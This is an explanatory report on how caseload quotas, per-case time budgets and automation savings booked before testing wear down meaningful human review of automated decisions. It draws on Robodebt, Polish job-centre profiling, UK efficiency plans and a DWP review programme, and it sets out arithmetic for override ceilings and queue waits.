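# Caseload quotas, time budgets and the loss of meaningful human review

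## What human review is and what limits it

Human review is the step in a machine-assisted decision at which a person checks the software's output before it takes effect. A welfare office may use a program to work out whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit, and a hospital may use one to mark suspicious areas on a scan. In both cases, a reviewer has to sign the decision and can either accept the output or override it, which means rejecting or changing it. The value of the signature depends on what the reviewer did before signing, which depends in large part on how many other files were waiting.

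The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, calls oversight meaningful when a person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes "ceremonial" review, a formal sign-off, from "substantive" review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Both end in the same signature, so the paperwork alone rarely shows which took place.

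### The steps of a review

Suppose somebody applies for housing support and the software recommends refusal because the applicant's income is too high. The reviewer reads the application and its supporting documents to form an independent view of the case, then compares that view with the software's output. The output gives a monthly income of 19,500, but the payslip gives 1,950. The reviewer has to notice the discrepancy and work out that the cause is a misplaced decimal point. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) has a similar example, in which an algorithm flags possible fraud because of a misplaced comma and a person quickly recognises the typing error. It also mentions an address field that is empty because the applicant's address is protected.

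A reviewer who notices an error still has to override the output, which may require a phone call to the applicant, another form or a supervisor's approval. The reviewer then has to write down reasons that the applicant or an appeal body can follow.

Each step takes time, and disagreeing with the software takes longer than agreeing. A reviewer who agrees can click after reading the file, or without reading it, while one who disagrees still has to complete the call, the form and the written reasons. Reviewers who are short of time therefore have a reason to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers to document a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. That would narrow the gap but add minutes to every file.

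The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the review will be, but it declines to name an ideal time because that depends on the decision. In an example from the European Data Protection Supervisor, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

Meaningful review requires more than time. The EDPS, drawing on Sterz and colleagues, says a reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer with plenty of time still can't reject a decision if the software has no option to do so. But the other conditions lose much of their value without time, since a reviewer who has no chance to read the information can't use it to protect anyone.

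### Why laws and organisations rely on it

Human review appeals to lawmakers because it seems to combine software's consistency with a person's ability to see that a case is unusual. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend such oversight. Canada's federal government requires a human to make the final decision when agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".

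The GDPR's wording gives organisations their own reason to keep a person in the process, because a decision falls outside the restriction on automated decisions if the person's involvement is real. The UK's version of the law now says this explicitly. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells employers either to make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about each candidate or to accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards for those. Whether involvement is meaningful in law depends on more than how long the review takes. An employer that buys software to save labour thus has an incentive to keep a reviewer in the process but also to keep the review short.

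Green thinks the reliance is misplaced, and reads most of the research as suggesting that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. In Green's view, the policies then do harm by creating a false sense of security and letting agencies and vendors shift blame for a bad system onto junior staff. Green wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. The EDPS is less pessimistic and thinks the effectiveness of oversight depends on design and working conditions. More staff would help if reviewers fail mainly because they are rushed, but if people are simply poor at checking machines, longer reviews would cost more and catch few errors.

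### How advice becomes a decision

A decision is de facto automated when a human formally makes it but almost never changes the system's output or has no time to examine it. A shift in the reviewer's habits can bring this about without any announcement or change to the statute, the job description or the form.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they were offered. Staff interviewed each person, the program scored each answer from 0 to 8, and the total determined the profile. Staff were allowed to override the profile, but they treated it differently even though they used the same software under the same law. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), many treated the computer as the "ultimate decision maker", while others used the profile as one part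 of a broader assessment and sometimes adjusted it to suit the person.

Blind trust does not explain well why staff deferred to the tool, since 44% of job-centre staff told an official evaluation that it was useless in their everyday work. The EDPS points to excessive workloads, limited training and local managers who discouraged or forbade overrides. The Dutch Data Protection Authority adds that advisers rarely went against the output because they feared punishment for mistakes, and that a staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, groups the influences on staff under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and argues that earlier research focused too much on individuals' mental limits. Workload therefore contributed to deference in the Polish case, but these accounts do not show how much.

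A single reviewer can also do both kinds of review. The ICO describes a hiring manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. Most of the employers it dealt with had believed that their tools only supported decisions, and they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores when there were many applications. In health insurance, reporters have alleged that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent seconds on each claim.

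### Four controls on a reviewer's time

Managers control how long a review lasts in four main ways, which discussions of workload often confuse. A throughput target is the number of cases a reviewer or team has to finish in a given period, and it becomes a quota when missing it has consequences. A per-case time budget is the average working time available for one case, whether a manager sets it openly or it results from staffing and volume. The staffing level is the number of reviewers. A productivity dashboard shows how many cases each person has finished, usually beside their colleagues' figures.

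A hypothetical office shows how caseload quotas and time budgets can each lead to the loss of meaningful human review. Ten reviewers decide applications for housing support. Each has six hours a day for files and spends twenty minutes on each one, so finishes 18 a day. Together they keep up with the 180 new applications that arrive daily, but several thousand older ones remain in a backlog. The office then buys software that drafts every decision.

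The manager could push reviewers towards six minutes per file in four ways. To clear the backlog, the manager might set a target of 60 files per reviewer per day, which allows six minutes for each file in six hours of work. The manager might instead set no daily target but write a time budget of six minutes per file into the rota. A third option is to cut seven of the ten posts, on the theory that the software now does most of the work, which leaves three people to share 180 new files a day, or 60 each. Finally, the manager might keep all ten reviewers and set no number, but put up a dashboard that ranks them by files closed. Because nobody likes to be at the bottom, the slower reviewers drift over some months towards the pace of the fastest colleague, who closes 60 a day.

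The differences affect how easily review time can be restored. The manager who set the target can withdraw it the same afternoon, but the manager who cut the posts has no target to withdraw. If the three remaining reviewers return to twenty minutes per file, they finish 54 applications a day and leave 126 untouched. That office will also truthfully tell an auditor that it has no quotas.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, expresses the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the reviewer time needed to review one output at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. In the office with three reviewers, V × L is 3,600 minutes a day and C is 1,080, or 30% of what the work needs. Either some files go unreviewed or each is reviewed less thoroughly, and both reduce the chance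 of catching an error.

But the inequality is reliable only if the value of L is accurate. Twenty minutes was the right figure before the software arrived, but if the program also finds the relevant payslip and places it beside the application, a careful review might now take twelve minutes, or even six. A fall in minutes per file is therefore a reason to look for missed errors, but it does not prove that there are any.

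Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and produced debt notices from the differences. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

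### Haste and deference

Two separate tendencies explain why a short review might let errors through. The first is the speed–accuracy trade-off, in which a person makes more errors when they have to do the same task faster. It occurs even without computers, such as when a clerk adds up columns by hand. The trade-off applies to the same person doing the same task, so an expert who works faster than a beginner and makes fewer mistakes does not contradict it. Neither does a reviewer who speeds up because software has removed part of the work.

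Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. For example, a reviewer may see "refuse" at the top of the screen and read the file looking for confirmation, or a radiologist may pass over a shadow because the software did not mark it. Both can happen even when the reviewer has plenty of time. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also describes the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust a tool that is more accurate than they are. More time could then lead to worse decisions, if reviewers use it to overturn correct outputs.

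Haste and deference to the software plausibly reinforce each other, since a hurried reviewer needs a shortcut and the software's answer is already on the screen. But they need different remedies: more time addresses haste, while deference may need training, a redesigned screen, or a rule that reviewers form their own view before they see the output.

### What a low override rate can mean

Organisations often use the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, to show that their reviewers are paying attention. A low rate may mean that the tool makes few errors, or that reviewers are not really checking its outputs.

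Override logs don't show how many errors reviewers missed. Two offices could each handle 1,000 files and record ten overrides, a rate of 1%, with every override correcting a software error. If the software was wrong 12 times in the first office and 100 times in the second, reviewers missed two errors in the first and 90 in the second, but the override logs would be identical. Likewise, a Polish adviser who disagreed with a profile but left it alone for fear of having to explain the change would appear in the log as having agreed.

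To tell the offices apart, somebody has to check the files that the reviewers approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of agreements. This is one form of quality assurance sample, a set of finished cases that somebody re-examines to estimate how many were wrong. The Dutch Data Protection Authority treats the override rate as a starting point and suggests adding deliberately misleading outputs to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists override frequency and error detection rate as separate indicators.

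A high correction rate does not prove that human review is meaningful either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point and recommends that auditors consider correction rates together with the time spent on reviews and the reasons for rejection, and examine individual cases closely. Frequent overrides may only mean that the software is bad, and the EDPS says a system should not be used if it needs constant human correction to work properly.

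### From the budget to the missed error

Pressure on reviewers can begin with a booked saving. An organisation books a saving when it expects new software to save working time and subtracts that saving from its budget, or counts it in a forecast, before anyone has measured it. To stay within the smaller budget, the organisation cuts posts or leaves them empty. The caseload does not shrink to match, so managers raise the throughput target and the time per case falls. Reviewers then miss more errors. By the time appeals or audits reveal those errors, experienced staff have left and the money for their salaries has gone elsewhere, which makes the cuts hard to reverse.

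That hypothesis has several steps, and it can fail at any of them. The saving may be real. Managers may keep the staff and move them to harder cases. The software may shorten the work that a proper review requires, so that reviewers spend fewer minutes and miss no more errors than before. An organisation that has cut too many reviewers may be able to hire reviewers again. Checking the early steps requires budget papers and staffing figures, checking the middle ones requires working-time records, and finding missed errors requires a second review of cases already signed off.

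## How automation savings enter public budgets before the tools are tested

An automation saving often starts as an estimate, from a pilot or a supplier, of how many minutes a tool will save on each case. Analysts multiply the minutes by the yearly caseload to get hours, then divide the hours by one employee's working year to get posts. The finance team calculates what those posts cost and takes the total out of a future year's budget. Some managers then lay people off, as Michigan did when it automated its unemployment insurance system. Others cut posts less visibly by refusing permission to replace reviewers who leave.

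### Twenty minutes per case

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year, and a pilot finds that software saves caseworkers 20 minutes of drafting on each. That adds up to 33,333 hours a year. If an employee works 1,400 hours a year after holidays, sickness and training, the agency can book a saving of about 24 full-time equivalents (FTEs), the working time of 24 full-time employees. At £40,000 a post, its budget falls by £960,000.

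But the pilot timed only the drafting. Someone also has to check each draft, which takes 5 minutes, and one draft in ten needs 30 minutes of rework.

| | Average minutes per case | Hours a year | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting time saved | 20 | 33,333 | 23.8 |
| Checking every draft | −5 | −8,333 | −6.0 |
| Reworking 10% of drafts | −3 | −5,000 | −3.6 |
| True saving | 12 | 20,000 | 14.3 |

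The actual saving is about 14 posts. An agency that cuts 24 removes the 8 minutes per case that its staff needed for checking and rework. The budget then no longer funds the review, even though nobody decided to abolish it.

The mistake can also go unnoticed, because rework happens only when a reviewer finds something wrong. If the remaining staff stop checking, the rework stops too. The agency then decides its 100,000 cases on time with 24 fewer people, and the forecast appears to have come true because the staffing figures do not show that up to 10,000 bad drafts have gone out.

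Small changes in the assumptions greatly affect the saving. If a careful check takes 10 minutes instead of 5, the true saving drops to about 8 posts. If half the drafts need rework, there is no saving. The saving also depends on how the freed time is spread across staff. If 500 caseworkers share the 100,000 cases, each handles 200 a year, about one per working day, and gains 20 minutes a day. The agency can turn that into 24 posts only by moving cases between people, and in the meantime the caseworkers may have found other uses for the 20 minutes.

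The UK government's counting rules deal with part of this. The Office for Value for Money's *10 Year Efficiency Projections* (2025) separates cash-releasing efficiencies, where the same output costs less, from non-cash-releasing ones, where the same spending produces more. If a probation officer uses time saved by automation to see more offenders, the gain may be real, but it releases no money. Cutting the budget by the value of that time would take away hours the officer is already using.

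The rules also require departments to compare their spending with what they would have spent without the investment, and to report savings before and after subtracting its cost. HMRC, the UK tax authority, plans to invest £605 million in digital services and expects gross savings of £678 million over ten years, or £73 million net. On its yearly figures, total savings do not exceed total costs until the tenth year.

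Savings reported net of investment may still leave out the cost of checking. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) gives digital infrastructure and transition as examples of the costs that departments should subtract. Reviewers' time is a running cost, so it should show up when a department compares its actual spending with the baseline, but a forecast based on minutes recorded in a pilot can easily omit it. The Treasury's definition of efficiency also excludes cuts "where the intended result is a reduction in outputs or service quality", but it is less clear how unintended falls in quality are treated. Unless someone re-examines finished cases, a department could miss the decline and report the saving in good faith.

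### Robodebt as a budget measure

Australia counted the savings from its Robodebt scheme in its budget before it had run a pilot. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had been comparing recipients' reported earnings with tax records for years. Officers examined discrepancies one at a time and could ask the recipient or the employer what had been paid. The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year, far fewer than the number of discrepancies in the data, so the unexamined files looked like a source of savings.

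In late 2014 and early 2015 the department developed a proposal that removed the officer from the investigation. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a computer would take a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compare the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department would infer that the person had under-reported their income and invite them to provide evidence against this. If they didn't, it would demand the money back.

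Averaging badly misstates the fortnightly earnings of anyone whose income varies. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the computer would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. An officer with a payslip or an employer's letter could have corrected this.

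The department had passed the work of finding payslips to the recipients, who had to do it unpaid, sometimes for jobs they had held as long ago as 2010–11. Its accounts would therefore show a large saving in labour even if the total labour had barely changed.

The proposal moved through the budget process quickly. The department sent it to the social services minister on 12 February 2015, and the minister authorised further work eight days later. On 25 March the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it as a measure for the 2015–16 budget. It was part of one of the social services portfolio's 51 proposals, so ministers can't have spent long on it. The department began a pilot only later that year, when the government was already counting on a welfare savings programme of A$1.2 billion.

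The royal commission that investigated Robodebt found that the submission to the committee did not disclose the use of income averaging or the legal obstacles to it. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had already advised that using averages to determine entitlement was unlawful. Ministers therefore approved a forecast of recovered debts without knowing that many of the debts might have no legal basis.

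Later budget measures expanded the scheme, and the savings forecasts grew with it. Public criticism had grown by the end of 2016, and in January 2017 the department paused the scheme to make improvements. The scheme resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in April that it was operating consistently with the law. It continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security legislation. The government then cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected.

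According to the royal commission's 2023 report on Robodebt, the Australian government had forecast savings of about A$4.7 billion from the original and later measures together. The original savings forecast assumed that people owed every debt they failed to disprove. The scheme instead cost about A$565 million more than it saved, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

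In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the policy department in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

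The Australian National University's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* summarises the work of the researcher Jacob Priergaard, who puts more weight on the budget process. Every year, central departments told the agencies to find savings and to offset any new spending. The Department of Human Services delivered services but did not make policy, so it could not save money by redesigning a benefit, only by becoming more efficient or enforcing the existing rules more strictly. Over about three decades, it met these demands with new compliance measures almost every year, many of which used data-matching. Until Robodebt, people had always taken part in the decisions based on the matching.

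This history helps explain the proposal, although the university adds that it did not make Robodebt inevitable or excuse breaking the law. Deception and budget pressure are compatible explanations, since the demand for savings gave officials a reason to propose the scheme and the omissions helped it get through Cabinet.

They lead to different remedies, though. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks changes already made after the royal commission, including improvements to the budget process, should prevent this type of corrupt conduct from recurring. The Australian National University says the royal commission's recommendations are not enough while agencies still have to produce offsetting savings each year. Both could be right, since even an honest official can submit an untested saving.

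Unlike the invented agency's savings, most of Robodebt's promised savings were to come from recovered debts, and much less from cutting reviewers' salaries. Robodebt is strong evidence that a government can budget for savings from automation before a trial, but weaker evidence about what happens when the savings come from cutting jobs.

### The UK's efficiency plans

Staff posts matter more in the UK's plans. The Office for Value for Money's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025) set out efficiencies worth £13.8 billion a year by 2028–29, equal to 4% of departments' planned day-to-day budgets for 2025–26. Common themes included digital technology and AI, changes to the workforce, and changes to the use of buildings.

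The Home Office, which is responsible for policing and immigration, planned gains of £533 million a year while it was piloting AI tools for asylum caseworkers. It attributed £380 million of this to structural and workforce changes, including more automation and AI. It also listed "careful recruitment controls", which it said it would set to protect operational capacity. The £380 million covers police forces as well as the department, and includes some savings that do not release cash. The Home Office did not say how much depended on AI, so outsiders cannot use the figure to work out how many posts AI was supposed to replace, or in which teams.

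Some of the plans relied on tools that departments were still testing. The Ministry of Justice expected digital reform to save £121 million a year by 2028–29, partly through technology for supervising offenders in the community. It was developing remote check-ins for those offenders and estimated that, if the pilots succeeded, expanding them could release around 27,000 hours of probation staff time a year, or about 19 posts at 1,400 hours each. The housing ministry estimated that using AI for routine tasks would save 500,000 staff hours a year, the equivalent of 357 posts, and expected its efficiency plans as a whole to enable a smaller workforce. Both ministries published estimates of the time released, but neither set out how much time staff would need to check the tools' output.

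The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025, estimated that fully digitising public services could bring savings and productivity benefits of more than £45 billion a year, or roughly 4 to 7% of public sector spending. Much of this potential benefit would be freed-up time, which a finance ministry cannot spend. The gains that departments plan for 2028–29 add up to less than a third of the £45 billion, even with non-digital measures included. If the government treated the full amount as money it could soon remove from budgets, it would repeat the invented agency's mistake on a national scale.

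There was some reason to defend the plans. The technology department judged the digital and AI plans "credible and deliverable in aggregate", provided departments kept investing in digital foundations. The government published a target for each department, which lets outsiders check them. The Office for Value for Money quotes a letter in which the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, approved of the principles. One of these was that efficiencies should be genuine improvements and not spending cuts.

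The government also said that it would reinvest the National Health Service's share of the savings, which is most of the total (£8.95 billion of the £13.8 billion), in the health service. A hospital that treats more patients with the same staff has not necessarily lost any reviewers. Excluding the health service leaves about £4.9 billion a year for everything else.

The judgement that the plans are deliverable in aggregate is also less reassuring for an individual reviewer than for the Treasury. If one office saves 10 posts fewer than forecast and another saves 10 more, the total is right, but the first office is still 10 reviewers short. The judgement also came from the department that had published the £45 billion estimate, not from a sceptical outsider.

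Economists also doubted the total. City AM's *IFS chief suggests Treasury ‘making up numbers’ over DOGE-style Whitehall cuts* reports that Paul Johnson, then director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a think tank, disputed the estimates. Later in 2025 the IFS calculated that the spending plans implied public sector productivity growth of 1.0% a year, according to Reuters. Growth averaged 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, and 0.7% between 2009 and 2019. The plans therefore required faster growth than in that last, fairly good decade, which is ambitious but not absurd. The Institute for Government, another think tank, rejected the idea that "back office" savings could be large enough, and expected cuts to reach frontline services such as jobcentres and probation.

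In the November 2025 budget, ministers cut planned spending on public services for 2028–29 and 2029–30 and described the cuts as additional efficiency savings (Institute for Fiscal Studies, *The public finances more of everything*, 2025). The cuts halved the planned real-terms growth in day-to-day spending. Harvey-Rich, in *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions* (October 2026), urged ministers to concentrate on the ambitious plans that departments already had.

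The UK government now expects every department to find efficiencies of at least 1% in all future years, which partly resembles the yearly demands that Priergaard blames for Robodebt. But the Home Office makes policy as well as delivering services, so it has more ways of saving money than the Australian agency had.

The first reported results look better than the critics might have expected. HM Treasury announced in October 2026 that departments had delivered £16 billion of efficiencies and savings in 2025–26, well above a target of 2% of their budgets. Of this, £9.2 billion came from efficiencies and £7.2 billion from other reductions in planned spending, such as cancelled projects or lower demand. Technology and digital transformation appears to be the smallest category of efficiency, at £366 million, or 4% of efficiencies, though some savings from automation may be counted under workforce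 changes, which came to £1.9 billion. Departments supplied the figures, and the Treasury checked them with their finance teams but did not have them independently audited. The figures cover the year before the £13.8 billion plans began, so they can't show whether those plans will work. The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* (2026) called on the chancellor to publish as much detail as the previous government had.

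Detail would help, but departments also need an agreed way to calculate savings. In July 2026, the National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026) recommended that the Treasury issue guidance on how departments should calculate workforce savings from digital technology and report the savings they achieve. The aim was to make estimates more robust and consistent, and the report also warned against over-optimistic productivity assumptions. The recommendation came more than a year after the government had published its efficiency plans. To be useful, the guidance would have to require an estimate of checking and rework. Otherwise, two departments with identical tools could book savings of 24 and 14 posts and both claim to have followed the rules.

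Booked savings had not yet made the civil service smaller overall. It employed 555,000 people at the end of 2025, the most since 2006. Some departments shrank, including the Cabinet Office, which lost 1,225 people during the year, but HMRC gained 4,570 as it hired more staff to enforce tax rules. National totals can't rule out cuts to a particular team of reviewers, but they are evidence against any claim that efficiency targets always reduce staff numbers.

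### A forecast saving that needed more reviewers

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions approached welfare overpayments differently from Australia. Its Targeted Case Review programme looks for mistakes and fraud in existing claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Simple rules select most of the claims. An agent then examines the evidence and interviews the claimant by telephone, and only a person can change the payment.

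These savings were also counted in advance. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the government gave DWP dedicated money for work on fraud and error because it expected lower benefit spending in return. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which independently produces the UK's official fiscal forecasts, included the expected reduction in its figures. But the plan depended on hiring people, and the programme grew from seven agents in February 2022 to an average of about 6,000 in 2024–25.

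Each cell below gives the department's expectation first and the result second.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (FTE) | 430 / 946 | 3,430 / 3,039 | 5,930 / 6,061 |
| Cases per agent per day | none set / 0.58 | 1.20 / 0.57 | 0.89 / 1.07 |
| Cases completed | 30,000 / 25,000 | 337,000 / 202,000 | 737,000 / 924,000 |
| Share of cases found incorrect | 34% / 32% | 25% / 24% | 24% / 20% |
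| Estimated savings | £9m / £14m | £115m / £89m | £401m / £478m |

DWP expected to save £525 million over the three years and estimates that it saved £581 million, 11% more. The programme cost about £358 million, so it returned roughly £1.60 for each pound spent. Part of that return is an estimate, because DWP counts future overpayments it believes it has prevented as well as past ones it has found.

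The individual forecasts were much less accurate than the total. In 2023–24 DWP expected each agent to review 1.20 cases a day, but the average was 0.57. If DWP had cut the review team in advance based on that forecast, it would have had far too few people. Instead it lowered the forecast to 0.89 for the following year and kept adding staff. When it could not recruit enough, it hired a contractor, which had about 2,600 full-time-equivalent staff working on reviews by January 2025.

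In 2024–25 the programme beat its savings forecast because agents completed 25% more cases than planned. The estimated saving per case was about £517, below the expected £544, and agents found 20% of cases to be incorrect instead of the expected 24%. The selection rules may have picked out fewer incorrect claims, or faster agents may have missed more errors. The National Audit Office does not attribute the shortfall to haste, and at 1.07 cases a day an agent still had most of a working day for each one.

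In December 2021, DWP thought it could save £2 billion by 2026–27. By the 2025 audit, it expected to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. The £581 million saved so far is 4% of that. To save the rest, DWP would have to average about £2.6 billion a year for five years, more than five times what it saved in 2024–25.

The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Welfare trends report* (2026) puts the number of additional review staff at 6,900 by March 2025, all now in place. It reports that DWP nonetheless expects the programme to reduce overpayments by £3.2 billion in 2030–31, £3.0 billion more than in 2024–25. The forecast assumes that the reviews take several years to have their full effect. This is plausible, since correcting a claim today also prevents overpayments next year, but it means that most of the saving depends on this assumption rather than on further hiring.

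Overpayments fell from 9.7% of Universal Credit spending in 2024–25 to 8.5% in 2025–26. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) thinks that extra work by DWP and the return of checks suspended in 2020 both contributed to the decline since the pandemic, but nobody has separated the two effects precisely. The OBR calls the effectiveness of new initiatives highly uncertain, partly because reviewers may find less as the remaining fraud and error shrinks. If they do find less, DWP will have to find the money elsewhere, accept a shortfall or ask each agent to get through more cases in a day.

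## The arithmetic of a per-case time budget

When an agency asks each reviewer to finish more cases a day, it also limits how many of the software's outputs that reviewer can reject, even if it never forbids or mentions overrides. The working day has a fixed length and rejecting an output takes longer than accepting it, so each extra case leaves less time for overrides.

### The override ceiling

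Let T be the minutes a reviewer has for files in a day and q the number of cases due. Checking an output and agreeing with it takes a minutes, while checking it and overriding it takes d minutes. A reviewer who overrides k cases and accepts the rest needs (q − k)a + kd minutes. That total can't exceed T, so

k ≤ (T − qa) / (d − a)

The override ceiling is the largest number of outputs a reviewer can reject in a day and still finish the cases. It equals the time left after every case has had its basic check, divided by the extra time one override takes.

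The gap between a and d is usually large because an override needs a new assessment, written reasons and sometimes a supervisor's approval. *Flow-by-Flow* counts this follow-up work separately from judging whether the output is right.

Suppose a reviewer has seven hours for files (T = 420 minutes) and needs 5 minutes to check an output and agree with it, or 35 minutes to override it, and that 10% of the software's outputs are wrong.

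| Cases a day | Minutes per case | Override ceiling | Wrong outputs | Errors that stand, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.0 | 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 72 | 5.8 | 2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 84 | 5.0 | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

For every six cases added to the target, the reviewer has time for one fewer override. At 84 cases, the reviewer can read every file properly and spot every mistake but has no time to correct any. Reading every file and correcting every mistake would take 672 minutes, or more than eleven hours.

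The target of 60 is the one a manager is most likely to accept, because it allows seven minutes for a check that takes five. But the average case takes longer than that, because some outputs are wrong and have to be overridden. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, the time budget has to be at least a + e(d − a), which here is 8 minutes, or 52 cases a day. Even at 52, the reviewer has time for only five overrides a day, and if errors fall at random, about 42% of days will bring six or more. Unless the reviewer can carry work over to a quieter day, some errors on those days will also go uncorrected.

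An agency can create a ceiling like this without setting any target for overrides. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next. The Home Office told the ICO that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and that there are no targets for either. This is useful assurance that staff aren't directly pressured to agree, but an ordinary throughput target would still limit how many recommendations they could reject.

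Reviewers may also find quicker ways to disagree. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that some advisers in the Polish job centres worked around the profiling program without openly correcting it. If a workaround took 12 minutes instead of the 35 for an override, the reviewer with 60 cases could fit in 17 a day instead of 4. The applicant might be better off, but the file would contain no reasons for the change.

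### When the reviewer skims

So far we have assumed that the reviewer spends five minutes on every check and notices every error. A real reviewer facing 84 cases would probably read faster. We can model the effect by assuming that a reviewer who spends t minutes on a wrong output notices the error with probability 1 − e^(−t/5), where e ≈ 2.718. The reviewer then catches the most obvious mistakes in the first minute and fewer in each further minute.

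This curve is illustrative rather than measured, although researchers have measured the effect of reading speed in radiology. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a curve of the same shape in a mathematical model of people checking AI output. Unlike the curve here, theirs allows for errors that no amount of review would reveal.

For 84 cases, of which 8.4 are wrong, the curve gives these results. Each override still adds 30 minutes.

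| Minutes per check | Chance of noticing an error | Errors noticed | Minutes to check all and correct those noticed | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.5 | 130 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 33% | 2.8 | 250 | 5.6 |
| 3.5 | 50% | 4.2 | 420 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 63% | 5.3 | 580 | 8.4 |

At two minutes per check, the reviewer has plenty of time to correct the errors they notice, but they notice few. The limit is now noticing errors rather than correcting them, and about 5.6 of the 8.4 errors stand because nobody noticed them.

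In the last row, the reviewer who checks most carefully notices the most errors but corrects none, because the checks alone fill the day. Under this target, skimming protects applicants better than careful checking does, and the best steady pace is about three and a half minutes per case. Reviewers who speed up may have correctly worked out that this is the only way to leave time for any overrides, so a manager shouldn't assume that they have stopped caring.

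But even at the best pace, reviewers miss half the errors. With 60 cases, the same calculation gives about five minutes per check and 2.2 missed errors. Raising the target by 40% therefore nearly doubles the number of errors each reviewer misses in a day.

### Why staffing cuts lead to targets

A manager who has lost staff may not want to raise the target, but the queue makes it hard to avoid. Utilisation is the share of reviewers' available time that incoming work takes up. At 80% utilisation, reviewers are idle for a fifth of the day on average. This slack is useful because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others, but it looks like waste to anyone looking for savings.

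In the simplest queue, one reviewer handles cases one at a time, and both arrivals and handling times vary at random. If u is utilisation, a case waits on average u/(1 − u) times the average handling time before the reviewer starts on it. That is 4 times the handling time at 80% utilisation, 9 times at 90% and 19 times at 95%. For cases that take 20 minutes on average, the wait rises from 80 minutes to 3 hours and then to 6 hours 20 minutes. At 100% there is no stable average, and the backlog keeps growing.

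In an office of ten reviewers, each with a separate queue of this kind and 80% utilisation, cutting one post and sharing out the cases raises utilisation to 89% and doubles the average wait from 4 handling times to 8. Cutting a second post raises utilisation to 100%. Waits would be shorter if all the reviewers drew from one shared queue, but they would still climb steeply as utilisation approached 100%.

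Without money for more staff, the manager can still reduce waits sharply by cutting the minutes spent on each case. At 95% utilisation, trimming a 20-minute review to 17 minutes lowers utilisation to 81% and the average wait from 6 hours 20 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes. Applicants complain about waiting, and managers can see the improvement within weeks, but missed errors may not surface for months, if at all.

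Cutting staff in proportion to the time that software saves can still lengthen waits. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour checking a draft, but in 15% of tasks an error escapes the check and later needs a long repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, a saving of 15%. If an office moved all its work to the AI route and cut its reviewing capacity by the same 15%, utilisation would be unchanged, but their formula implies that the average wait would roughly double, because an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it.

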